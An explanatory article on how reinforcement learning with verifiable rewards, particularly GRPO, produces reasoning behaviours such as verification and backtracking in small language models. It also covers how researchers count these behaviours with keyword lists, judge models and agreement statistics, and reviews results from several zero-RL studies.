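# Emergent reasoning behaviours in small language models after reinforcement-learning training

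## What does it mean for a reasoning behaviour to emerge?

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it will usually write out some working before it states an answer. If researchers train the model by rewarding only correct final answers, the working often changes too. The model may begin to check intermediate results, abandon a failing approach, or split the problem into parts, even though none of these steps is rewarded directly. Researchers call these changes emergent reasoning behaviours. Much of the research uses small models, meaning those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

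Reinforcement-learning training usually starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Given a question, a base model may continue the document instead of answering. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that base models from the Llama and DeepSeek families answered more often when the question was placed in a template, a fixed piece of text that presents it as part of a conversation. The text a model writes before its final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

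Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good example answers, is the obvious way to get better traces out of a base model. If the examples contain checking, the model will probably learn to check, and this would not be surprising.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no worked examples to imitate. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name. The model answers a question, and a program sets the reward by checking the answer, without scoring the reasoning trace. For school word problems, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution. In *Tulu 3*, a match earned 10 points and a miss earned 0, though many later papers give 1 point for a match.

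Zero RL means running RLVR on a base model without SFT first. The *Tulu 3* models don't qualify because they went through imitation and preference training before RLVR. Zero RL is the cleaner experiment for studying emergence. The model has seen no example traces since pretraining, so any behaviour that appears must come from the pretraining text or from the reinforcement learning.

### One GRPO update, step by step

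*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of these experiments. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO does without the second model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. One update goes like this:

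1. Take a question and sample a group of G answers from the current model, each with its own trace. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Run the checker on each answer to get rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that answer did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

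4. Give that one number to every token in the answer. Adjust the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable.
5. Sample fresh answers from the updated model and start again.

The algorithm also limits how far one update can move any token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

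Suppose G is 8 and two answers are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wrote the formula in terms of the success rate p alone. A correct answer gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)).

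| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The fewer correct answers there are in a group, the more each one influences the update. So if an unusual way of working produces the only correct answer, a single update makes the model quite a lot more likely to work that way again.

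The top row matters most because the reward gives the model no direction to move in when all eight answers are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all eight answers are correct. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with both right and wrong answers.

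*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes this failure in a first attempt on a task that the base model could not do at all. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that RL cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer.

Although each update can only strengthen what sometimes succeeds, success on easy problems can change a model enough that it starts to solve hard ones too. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that the base model always failed. They tried methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment, but none raised its score above zero. When they added easier examples to the training set, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the original hard task.

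### A worked puzzle

The number game Countdown illustrates the mechanism. The player combines a few given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32, which (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 solves. The sum 25 + 3 + 4 also makes 32, but it fails under strict rules that require every number to be used exactly once. They chose the game because it requires planning and search but very little mathematical knowledge, so a failure is less likely to reflect a missing fact.

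Suppose a model samples eight traces for this puzzle. In six of them, it writes (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23 and submits that. In the other two, it writes the same line, notes that 23 is too low, moves the 3 inside the bracket and gets 32. GRPO gives every token in those two traces an advantage of +1.73, including the tokens of the note. This makes the model slightly more likely to compare its result with the target next time, even though the reward was for the correct answer and not for the comparison itself.

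The credit is crude. If both winning traces happened to open with "Okay", then "Okay" also got +1.73. Such coincidences should mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, while a behaviour that tends to appear with correct answers keeps gaining credit. Gandhi and colleagues, who trained with PPO rather than GRPO, state the same constraint, that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories".

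### Absent, rare or unrewarded

"Emergent" can mean at least three things here, and researchers do not always make clear which they intend. It can mean that the base model never produced the behaviour and the trained model does. It can mean that the behaviour was rare in the base model and training made it common. Or it can mean only that nobody rewarded the behaviour directly, regardless of whether or how often the base model produced it.

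Rare behaviours are easily mistaken for absent ones. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes reflection as emerging "from scratch" in Mistral-Small-24B, a model well above the small range, when verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. The difference between nearly 0% and 0% matters because GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in some responses.

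Most studies compare traces from before and after training. This can show that a rare behaviour became common, but it is much weaker evidence that the behaviour was absent before training. If a researcher reads 500 base-model traces and finds no backtracking, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size). The settings for the 8-billion-parameter RLVR run in *Tulu 3* allowed for 100,000 sampled answers. At a rate of 0.6%, about 600 of those answers would contain backtracking that training could reinforce.

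The remedy is to sample a lot and report an upper bound on the behaviour's rate. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, did this for the word "wait", which often opens a self-correction. The base model Qwen2.5-32B (again a larger one) produced it 0 times in 424,454 tokens, which puts the rate below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens with 95% confidence. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After zero RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times higher. A smaller sample would very likely have missed that single use, and the word would have looked new. Kou and colleagues suspect that it was latent in the base model.

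A model's measured performance before training also depends on how it is prompted. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of 500 competition problems. It scored 0.0% with one popular prompt template and 69.0% with no template. If a study measured its baseline with that template, almost anything the trained model did would look like a product of training.

To establish that a behaviour went unrewarded, one has to read the reward function; counting how often the behaviour appears is not enough. Zeng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no points for format, so no change in their traces was directly rewarded. Even then, the algorithm itself can alter traces. Liu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO objective divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the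 penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives, and training nudges wrong answers to become longer. Longer traces have more room for "wait" and everything else, so a raw count per answer can rise simply because the answers are longer.

### The "aha moment" and the turn to small models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made emergent reasoning behaviours famous. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they trained a base model of 671 billion parameters with GRPO and no SFT. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between designated tags. Over training, accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer. Partway through training, the model interrupted its work on an equation with nested square roots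 to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over the problem from the start. The team presented the passage as an "aha moment" for both the model and themselves.

Ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", together became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

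The reflection was not rewarded, since the reward covered only the answer and the tags. It is far less clear that the reflection was absent before training, because Liu and colleagues later found "wait" and even "Aha" in the untrained base model's answers. The timing of the late surge in "wait" also makes it hard to tell how much of it reflects a new way of working and how much reflects a higher limit on answer length. At step 8,200 the team doubled that limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and accuracy both jumped.

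Such questions are hard to settle with a 671-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues ran their study partly because smaller, less capable base models might not show the phenomenon at all. *DeepSeek-R1* gave mixed evidence on this. Early runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers lengthened. The DeepSeek team advised others to use large models, yet it also reported that Qwen2-Math-7B, after about 10,000 updates, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The team chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it predated the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, and so could not have learned from such a model's traces.

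Researchers also turned to small models because they cost less to train. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $202,000 at rental prices. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs, or 216 GPU-hours. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but R1-Zero took hundreds of times as many GPU-hours. A research group can afford to repeat the smaller run with another random seed, change one ingredient, or swap the base model and keep everything else fixed. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, using the same settings.

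A small model also takes little compute to study after training. Researchers can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one point in training, as often as they like; Zeng and colleagues tested theirs every five steps. Researchers can later draw several thousand more traces from any checkpoint or from the base model, which they need to tell whether a behaviour was absent or just rare.

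## How are reasoning behaviours identified and counted?

Researchers have to define a behaviour before they can count it across several thousand traces. Several studies use definitions that Gandhi and colleagues wrote for their Countdown experiments. Verification is checking a result, often by comparing it with what the problem asks for. Backtracking is explicitly abandoning a failed approach and trying another. Subgoal setting is proposing an intermediate step to aim for, and backward chaining is reasoning from the desired result back to the starting numbers. Because backward chaining did not suit their mathematics problems, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with enumeration, which is working through all the possible cases.

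Suppose the numbers in a Countdown puzzle are 4, 6, 9 and 25, the target is 92, and a model writes this (invented) trace:

| Line of the trace | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| I'll get close to 92 with three of the numbers, then adjust with the fourth. | Subgoal setting |
| 25 × 4 − 9 = 91. | None (ordinary calculation) |
| 91 is not 92, and the leftover 6 can't make up the difference. | Verification |
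| Starting from 25 × 4 isn't working, so I'll drop it and try something else. | Backtracking |
| Working back from the target, 92 + 4 = 96 and 96 = 16 × 6, so I need 16 from 25 and 9. | Backward chaining |
| 25 + 9 = 34, 25 × 9 = 225, 25 ÷ 9 isn't whole, 25 − 9 = 16. | Enumeration |
| So (25 − 9) × 6 − 4 = 92. | None (the answer) |

Raters could disagree even about this example. The backward-chaining line names an intermediate target of 16, so a rater could reasonably label it subgoal setting too. Studies also define the same word differently. The judge prompt in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counts verification only when a trace compares its current result with the target, whereas Zeng and colleagues also count checks on intermediate results. A line such as "25 × 4 is 100, yes, that's right" would therefore count as verification only under Zeng and colleagues' definition.

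### Making a loose label countable

Labels such as "integrating context" or "systematic analysis" are harder still. Two readers can agree that a trace seems systematic and then underline different sentences. To count such a thing, a researcher needs a definition that points to something in the text, examples of what does and doesn't qualify, and a rule for borderline cases. Here is how that might look for both labels:

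| | Integrating context | Systematic analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | The sentence takes a fact from the supplied passage and draws a conclusion from it | The trace names a set of cases and works through each one |
| Counts | "The passage says the shop shuts at 5, so the 5:30 delivery had to wait." | "x is even or odd. If it's even, the sum is 12. If it's odd, there is no solution." |
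| Doesn't count | "Let me read the passage carefully." | "Let me analyse this systematically." |
| Borderline rule | Repeating a fact without concluding anything from it doesn't count | A trace that skips a case counts only if it explains why that case can't matter |

Written out like this, "systematic analysis" turns out to be a strict kind of enumeration, and the researcher could drop the vaguer name.

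In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote a guidebook for labelling sentences. Many of its rules cover sentences that are easy to mislabel. "Wait" on its own is labelled monitoring because it is a pause with no content, but "Wait, the problem says..." is labelled reading because it goes back to the question. "Let's verify" announces a next step, which would normally make it planning, but it is labelled verification.

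The rule for classifying borderline cases can change a count a great deal. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and also monitors, evaluates or revises it. Under that rule, "91 is not 92" probably doesn't qualify, since the model is commenting on a number rather than its own reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with backtracking. If a model suggests four approaches in a row without pursuing any, a rater could record four backtracks, one, or none.

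These cases are hard to foresee, so researchers usually do better to try the rubric on a few traces first. *BiasTrace* (2026), which studies social bias in model reasoning, refined its definitions on 12 traces before two people labelled 100. It then dropped two labels on which agreement stayed poor.

### Keyword lists

The easiest way to count reasoning behaviours is to search each trace for words such as "wait" or "recheck". A keyword search can cover millions of tokens with little compute, and anyone who runs the same search on the same text gets the same count. Kou and colleagues searched more than 400,000 tokens of base-model output for "wait" in this way.

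A model can write a word associated with a reasoning behaviour without carrying out that behaviour. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with SFT on long example traces and without RL, that wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The paper lists "check" as a cue for self-verification, so this trace would score very highly for a behaviour it doesn't contain. The paper's cues for switching strategy in programming problems include "greedy", "sorting" and "hash map", which a model might well write while describing the only strategy it tried.

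Liu and colleagues had the same problem with "wait" and "try again", which often appeared in off-topic or invented material, so they kept only a few phrases that strongly suggest self-reflection. This removes false hits but misses more real cases.

One word can also account for most of what a keyword list detects. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections that a keyword list detected in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The paper takes this as a sign that "wait" reliably indicates reflection. The other words detected almost none, so the list would miss most reflection in a model that seldom writes "wait".

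Some checking uses no special words. Early in RL, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. The model was presumably still responding to whether each result matched the target, but a keyword count would show verification declining.

Zeng and colleagues counted reasoning behaviours in DeepSeek-Math-7B with both a keyword list and a judge model. Keyword counts stayed low and flat during training, while the judge model counts rose clearly. They concluded that the keywords were missing real behaviour, and gave an example of backtracking that they said contained none of the listed words. But the printed trace contains "Let's try again", and "try again" is on the list.

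### Judge models

A judge model reads another model's trace and labels the behaviours in it, following a rubric. Gandhi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and asked it four questions about each trace, one per behaviour. Each question gave examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification, and asked for the number of distinct occurrences. The team then averaged the counts. They set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from its answers and makes the counts repeatable. Repeatable counts can still be wrong, and Gandhi and colleagues report no comparison with human labels.

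A judge can recognise checks that a keyword search would miss, but it can also count steps that a stricter reader would not call checks. Zeng and colleagues told their judge to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". In one trace, about the angle between two lines, they credit the model with implicit verification for recalculating a dot product and two magnitudes. The trace computes each of these only once, and the angle formula needs all three, so this looks like ordinary calculation. The rise in DeepSeek-Math-7B may still be real, since they used the same prompt at every checkpoint, but a lenient judge has more to count in longer and more complete solutions.

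Liu and colleagues also used a language model as a detector and found that it could misclassify responses, particularly long and complex ones. RL usually makes responses longer, so the detector may well be less accurate on the trained model than on the base model. Some of the measured change would then come from the detector's errors.

Judges seem to be better at detecting a behaviour than at rating its quality. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), people and a judge agreed 89% of the time on whether a trace about a moral dilemma contained verification. When it did, they agreed 79% of the time on whether the verification was strong or weak.

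### Labelling every sentence

A judge that counts occurrences also has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving every sentence exactly one of eight labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor or answer. They took most of the labels from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher who studied recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

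Fifteen models each solved 100 olympiad-level problems, which produced 410,991 sentences. People labelled 7,067 of these, and Li and colleagues used them to test four candidate judges before choosing GPT-5 to label the full set. They also published every judge's mistakes, so readers can work out how each one did on verification alone. The human labellers put 1,148 sentences in that category.

| Judge | Agreement on all labels | Sentences flagged as verification | Flags that were right | Human-labelled verification found |
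| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 1,249 | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 855 | 91% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.9% | 1,298 | 71% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 1,409 | 66% | 80% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same overall agreement, yet GPT-5 found 46% more verification in the same text. So if one study reports more verification than another, the difference may be due entirely to the judge. Most comparisons between papers have this problem, because the papers used different judges, prompts or both.

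Sentence labels can miss behaviours that span several sentences. Backtracking isn't one of the eight functions, so a researcher has to infer it from the order of the labels, for instance when exploring follows verifying. The labels also record what a sentence is for, regardless of whether it succeeds. Verification made up 10.2% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and 11.4% of the tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but this difference doesn't show that the small model checks its work better.

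*ReasoningFlow* (2026) handles both problems somewhat better by labelling the links between steps. Some labels show whether a later comment on an earlier step is positive, uncertain or negative. Across three reasoning models, steps with positive comments were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. The comments are therefore related to correctness, although nearly half of the steps with negative comments were correct.

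### Building the list from the traces

All of these methods look only for behaviours that someone has already put on a list. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, worry that this leads researchers to overlook whatever they didn't expect. Their alternative, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), starts with an empty list and compares two models:

1. A language model reads two traces for the same question, one from each model, and describes in words how the reasoning differs. Its descriptions become the first features on the list.
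2. The language model labels a batch of other traces with these features. It can record only whether each feature is present, or label sentence by sentence and count how often it occurs.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the labels which model wrote a trace. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the language model reads that pair, proposes more features, and returns to step 2. The process normally ends once 20 rounds in a row have added nothing.

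Chen and colleagues applied LOT to 24,444 traces from 12 models. It beat a classifier built on Gandhi and colleagues' fixed list by 11.7% on average at telling apart Qwen3 models of different sizes. It also found behaviours that few people would think to include in such a list. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only programming tasks, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B used code in only 2% of them, and only to interpret diagrams supplied as code.

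On long traces from hard benchmarks, counting features distinguished two models better than recording which features were present, which often wasn't enough to tell them apart. The models may have been using much the same strategies at different rates. RL produces this kind of difference when it makes a rare behaviour common, and a study that records only presence would miss it.

The lists of features that a language model produces in LOT are fairly stable from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran LOT with five random seeds on one pair of models and got 93 features, which they grouped into 17 themes. Most themes appeared in at least four of the five runs.

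LOT is less suited to giving a complete inventory of behaviours because it looks for differences between two models. It can omit behaviours that both models show equally often, and it can stop once it has enough features to separate them. Its prompts also mention verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting as examples, so the list isn't entirely independent of earlier theory. LOT can't be expected to work unmodified on a base model and its RL-trained version, because a classifier could probably separate the two just by the base model's tendency to continue the text instead of answering, without any description of how either model reasons.

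### Puzzles that a program can check

A program can do part of the judging on formal puzzles. In Countdown, it can evaluate every line of arithmetic, confirm that the trace uses each number once, and test whether a remark like "too low" is true. With a target of 92, it would accept "91 is not 92" as a correct check and reject "91 is too high". This separates real checks from empty ones, which neither keywords nor sentence labels can do.

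*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models problems such as allocating houses according to people's preferences. A program did all the verification, while a judge model only extracted features from the traces, with word-for-word quotes wherever possible. A simple text search will show whether the judge made up a quote. The researchers settled the judge's questions after looking at about 50 traces and then kept them fixed for all 720.

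The method works only on steps that a program can parse, which rules out most ordinary mathematical prose. It also doesn't show why a step is there. If a trace repeats a correct calculation, the program can confirm the arithmetic, but the repetition might be a careful check or part of a loop like the one Ren and colleagues describe.

### Agreement can look better than it is

Suppose two people read the same 100 traces and mark whether each contains backtracking. Both say yes to 6 and no to 88. They disagree about the other 6, with each person saying yes to 3. Their agreement rate is 94%, which seems very high.

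But each person said yes only 9 times. Two people who each picked 9 traces at random would both say yes with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008 and both say no with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828. They would agree about 84% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far the observed agreement (p₀) gets from the chance level (pₑ) towards perfection:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} = 0.63$$

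A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The lower figure is fairer here because the two people agreed on only 6 of the 12 traces in which at least one of them saw backtracking. If backtracking had occurred in about half the traces, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

In an extreme case, *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an automatic test of whether an AI agent's answer was grounded in its tool results with a judge model's verdict, over 1,917 traces. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but kappa was only 0.09 because the automatic test passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%, rates at which chance alone gives about 75% agreement.

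Published kappas for reasoning behaviours are mostly higher than that. Li and colleagues report 0.83 for GPT-5 across all eight labels. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports 0.71 for whether a trace contains backtracking, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports 0.65 for whether it contains verification. But an average over a whole rubric can hide labels with low agreement. In *BiasTrace*, agreement between the judge and people ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 among the labels the team kept.

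Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. If the mistakes all go the same way, the judge's counts will be too high or too low even when agreement is good. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) therefore also reports the failure rate the judge found in 2,598 responses minus the rate humans found. The same subtraction would have shown that GPT-4.1 found 293 too few verification sentences in Li and colleagues' sample and GPT-5 found 101 too many.

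### Rare behaviours produce mostly doubtful flags

False flags distort counts most when a behaviour is rare, as many are in base models. Suppose backtracking occurs in 3% of a base model's traces and in 30% after reinforcement-learning training. At both stages, a judge detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other traces, which would be respectable accuracy.

| Out of 10,000 traces | Before training | After training |
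| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces with backtracking | 300 | 3,000 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 2,700 |
| False flags | 194 | 140 |
| Measured rate | 4.6% | 28.4% |
| Share of flags that are false | 42% | 5% |

Before training, about 42% of the flags are false. The judge's counts also understate the effect of training, showing a tenfold increase as sixfold.

If the base model never backtracked at all, this judge would still flag 2% of its traces, so a small positive count can't show that the behaviour was already there. To tell whether the behaviour is absent or rare, researchers have to read the flagged traces, which here means reading 464 traces instead of 10,000. They can also correct the rate if they know the judge's error rates, but they should measure those separately for the base and trained models, because the two models write very different text.

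### Longer traces change the count

Suppose a model verifies its work an average of 0.5 times per response before training and 1.0 times after, while its average response grows from 400 tokens to 1,200. Verification has doubled per response but fallen from 1.25 to 0.83 per 1,000 tokens. The trained model checks more often on each problem, but checking takes up a smaller part of what it writes.

Zeng and colleagues instead report the share of responses that contain a behaviour at least once. This measure also rises with length. If verification stayed at 1.25 per 1,000 tokens and occurred at random points in the text, about 39% of the 400-token responses would contain it at least once, compared with 78% of the 1,200-token ones. The share would double even though the model was no more likely to verify at any given point.

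The rate per response is probably the more natural measure for claims about how a model handles a problem, but claims that training shifted the model towards checking, beyond making it write more, require the rate per token. If a paper reports either rate and the average response length, readers can calculate the other rate.

### What a sound measurement reports

Studies should first report how often the behaviour occurs in the base model, before reinforcement learning. They should test it with the same questions, sampling settings and judge as the trained model, and with a prompt template that doesn't handicap the base model.

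Behaviours don't always move in one direction during training, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss large changes in between. Ren and colleagues tracked backtracking cues in a 14-billion-parameter model (above the small range, and again trained with SFT) on graduate-level science questions. In its wrong answers, the cues rose from 0.77 per 1,000 tokens before training to 26.81 at step 80, then fell to 9.93 by the last checkpoint, at step 640.

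Training with several random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Ren and colleagues repeated their main run with three seeds, but they report the spread only for accuracy and response length, so we don't know how much the backtracking curve varies between seeds. Studies of small models have little reason not to report the behaviours across seeds as well.

Studies should report the rate of each behaviour both per response and per token. They should also report the judge's agreement with human labels separately for each behaviour, giving kappa and the rates of missed cases and false flags. The labelled sample should include traces from before and after training, with enough positive cases to measure how many the judge misses. If a behaviour appears in 3% of base-model traces, a random sample of 100 would contain about three positive cases, too few to tell whether a judge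 catches 90% of cases or half.

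## Which behaviours appear in mathematical training?

Which behaviours appear depends heavily on the base model. Zeng and colleagues ran zero RL on ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, seven of them small. The training problems came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems graded from level 1 to 5). Each model trained on about 8,000 problems and earned reward only for correct answers. Each step sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, so 100 steps covered a model's problem set about 13 times and produced more than 800,000 answers.

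Zeng and colleagues tracked behaviours by giving the models problems from OlympiadBench, a harder set that they kept out of training. They used a judge model, GPT-4o, to check each response for backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration.

The two smallest models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, mainly learned to set subgoals by splitting problems into parts. They did this four to five times as often after training, and verification and enumeration also rose noticeably. Subgoal setting changed much less in models that already worked step by step.

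In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, enumeration and verification became three to four times as common, from low levels. Zeng and colleagues describe this as the first such increase in small models outside the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed because the behaviours were already common in the base model. A behaviour found in 60% of responses can't become four times as common, so measuring increases as multiples favours models that start low. Mistral-7B-v0.1 gained nothing, and all four behaviours stayed rare throughout its training.

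Accuracy rose in all seven small models, whether or not their behaviours changed:

| Model | Training problems | GSM8K, before and after | OlympiadBench, before and after | Average of six tests, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH levels 1–4 | 36.7% → 49.5% | 2.8% → 8.9% | 12.1% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH levels 3–5 | 55.7% → 74.4% | 6.5% → 21.0% | 18.5% → 36.1% |
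| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH levels 3–5 | 88.2% → 91.7% | 30.1% → 40.4% | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH levels 3–5 | 65.5% → 90.2% | 25.8% → 39.0% | 37.2% → 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K and MATH level 1 | 28.4% → 78.5% | 4.7% → 12.6% | 11.3% → 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K and MATH level 1 | 39.7% → 79.2% | 3.1% → 5.3% | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GSM8K and MATH level 1 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 2.4% → 4.1% | 5.3% → 18.6% |

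Mistral-7B-v0.1 more than tripled its GSM8K score without gaining any of the four behaviours, so a model can improve on easy problems without them. Some of the improvement probably came from more basic changes. Base models often fail to stop after answering, for instance, and training can fix that.

The models also trained on different problems, because Zeng and colleagues matched difficulty to ability, so it is hard to attribute the contrast between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to the base models alone. Comparing accuracy before and after training has a similar but smaller problem, because the base models always chose the most probable next token, while the trained models sampled at random.

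### What the labels pick up

Zeng and colleagues give before-and-after examples, one of which illustrates verification in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The problem asks for the sum of the roots of an equation that simplifies to 5x³ − 6x² + 24x + 1 = 0. The trained model tests x = 1/5, gets 140/25, writes that this equals 0, and accepts 1/5 as a root. It then divides the cubic by (x − 1/5), finds two more supposed roots, and adds the three together to get 6/5.

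The answer, 6/5, is correct even though the trace used a false root. Dividing this cubic by (x − r) and ignoring any remainder always leaves a quadratic whose roots add up to 6/5 − r, so adding r back gives 6/5 for any r. A reward for correct answers would have given the whole trace full credit, including the failed check.

DeepSeek-Math-7B did better on a problem about sequences of prime numbers. It computed 2⁵ − 1 = 31, which is prime, then 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89, which isn't, and correctly concluded that the longest possible run of primes has length 2. These were real checks, but the model followed only one starting value to the end and never showed that the others couldn't give a longer run.

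Before reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek-Math-7B base model replied to a question about the angle between two lines by saying it wasn't sure what "the set of points" meant. A response that doesn't attempt the problem can't contain verification, so part of the measured rise in verification may come from the model starting to attempt the problems. Zeng and colleagues chose their examples to show improvement, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the base model replied this way.

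Most of the labelled traces also ended in wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 5.3% of OlympiadBench problems after training, so about 19 out of 20 responses in its final behaviour counts were wrong. The counts come from problems that are mostly too hard for the model, and it may behave quite differently on problems like the ones it trained on.

Backtracking is largely missing from these results. Zeng and colleagues describe a dramatic rise only in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Mazes provide better evidence for small models because researchers can measure backtracking in them without a judge. *BODHI* (2026) placed models at about 2,500 dead ends where they could reach the goal only by reversing the last move, and measured the probability that each model gave to that move. In SmolLM3-3B, the average was 6.5% after distillation (training on another model's outputs) and 16.9% after RLVR.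 In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.7% after distillation and 15.4% after RLVR. These are large increases, but even the RLVR models gave the only useful move a low probability.

### Why longer responses are poor evidence

Response length grew in nine of the ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had the largest average accuracy gain, at 22.3 percentage points. Its context window is only about 4,000 tokens, which left less room for its responses to grow.

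Responses can also grow longer because a model is producing gibberish. Mistral-7B-v0.1's average response length rose, but when Zeng and colleagues read the responses, they found an incoherent mixture of languages. To catch such cases, they track the share of responses cut off at the length limit (the clip ratio) and the average length of responses that end normally. Most models had a clip ratio below 5%, and their completed responses grew steadily. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a high clip ratio, and the length of its completed responses fluctuated widely.

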